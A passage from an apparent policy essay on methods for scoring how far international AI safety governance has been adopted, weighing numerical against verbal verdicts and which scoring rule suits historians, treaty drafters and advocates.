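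Verbal verdicts are no more accurate than numerical scores, and they make disagreements harder to find. Two officials could agree that the world has "partly adopted" the safety project while one is thinking of an international network with no budget and the other of a well-funded British institute. On the common scale, the first official would give 0.5 and the second 0.8. They would soon discover that they disagree about national bodies, a substantive question they could then argue about.

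This is a good defence of the individual marks and the written tests behind them. It is a weaker defence of the totals, because people can quote a total without the rule that produced it. The World Internet Conference tells readers not to treat its assessment as a ranking of countries, but that kind of warning is easily lost when someone copies a chart into a presentation. Totals also hide differences. The UN panel's score for consensus building and the EU's for monitoring are both 0.7, but the panel doesn't have enough secure funding, while the EU has plenty and does only part of the task.

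This section uses two decimal places so that readers can check the arithmetic. In ordinary use, it would be better to round to one and print the five marks beside any total.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

A historian who wants to know what changed after July 2023 should use the gain, together with scores at several cut-off dates, because the function rule alone would count standards work that ISO and IEC had begun years earlier. The historian should also record names, without adding them to the score, because a phrase that appears in a proposal and later in a negotiating draft may be evidence of influence.

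The all-features rule is a good starting point for someone drafting a treaty because it turns every missing feature into an item for negotiation. The drafter can then use the five marks to see what kind of agreement could help. On monitoring, the EU has legal powers but lacks American and Chinese participation, which stronger powers would not fix. The G7's Hiroshima framework can neither require companies to report nor verify their reports, and recruiting more members would not change that.

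Advocates often need to show whether a campaign is making progress, and the function rule suits them because small improvements change the score. It also gives them the most room to choose a convenient answer. Someone who wants governments to pay for an international safety laboratory can leave out national institutes and report 0.5, while a minister who thinks the existing institutes are enough can include them and report 0.8. Either figure is defensible if it is published with its rule, but an advocate who wants to persuade opponents should also publish the figure that supports the opponents' position.
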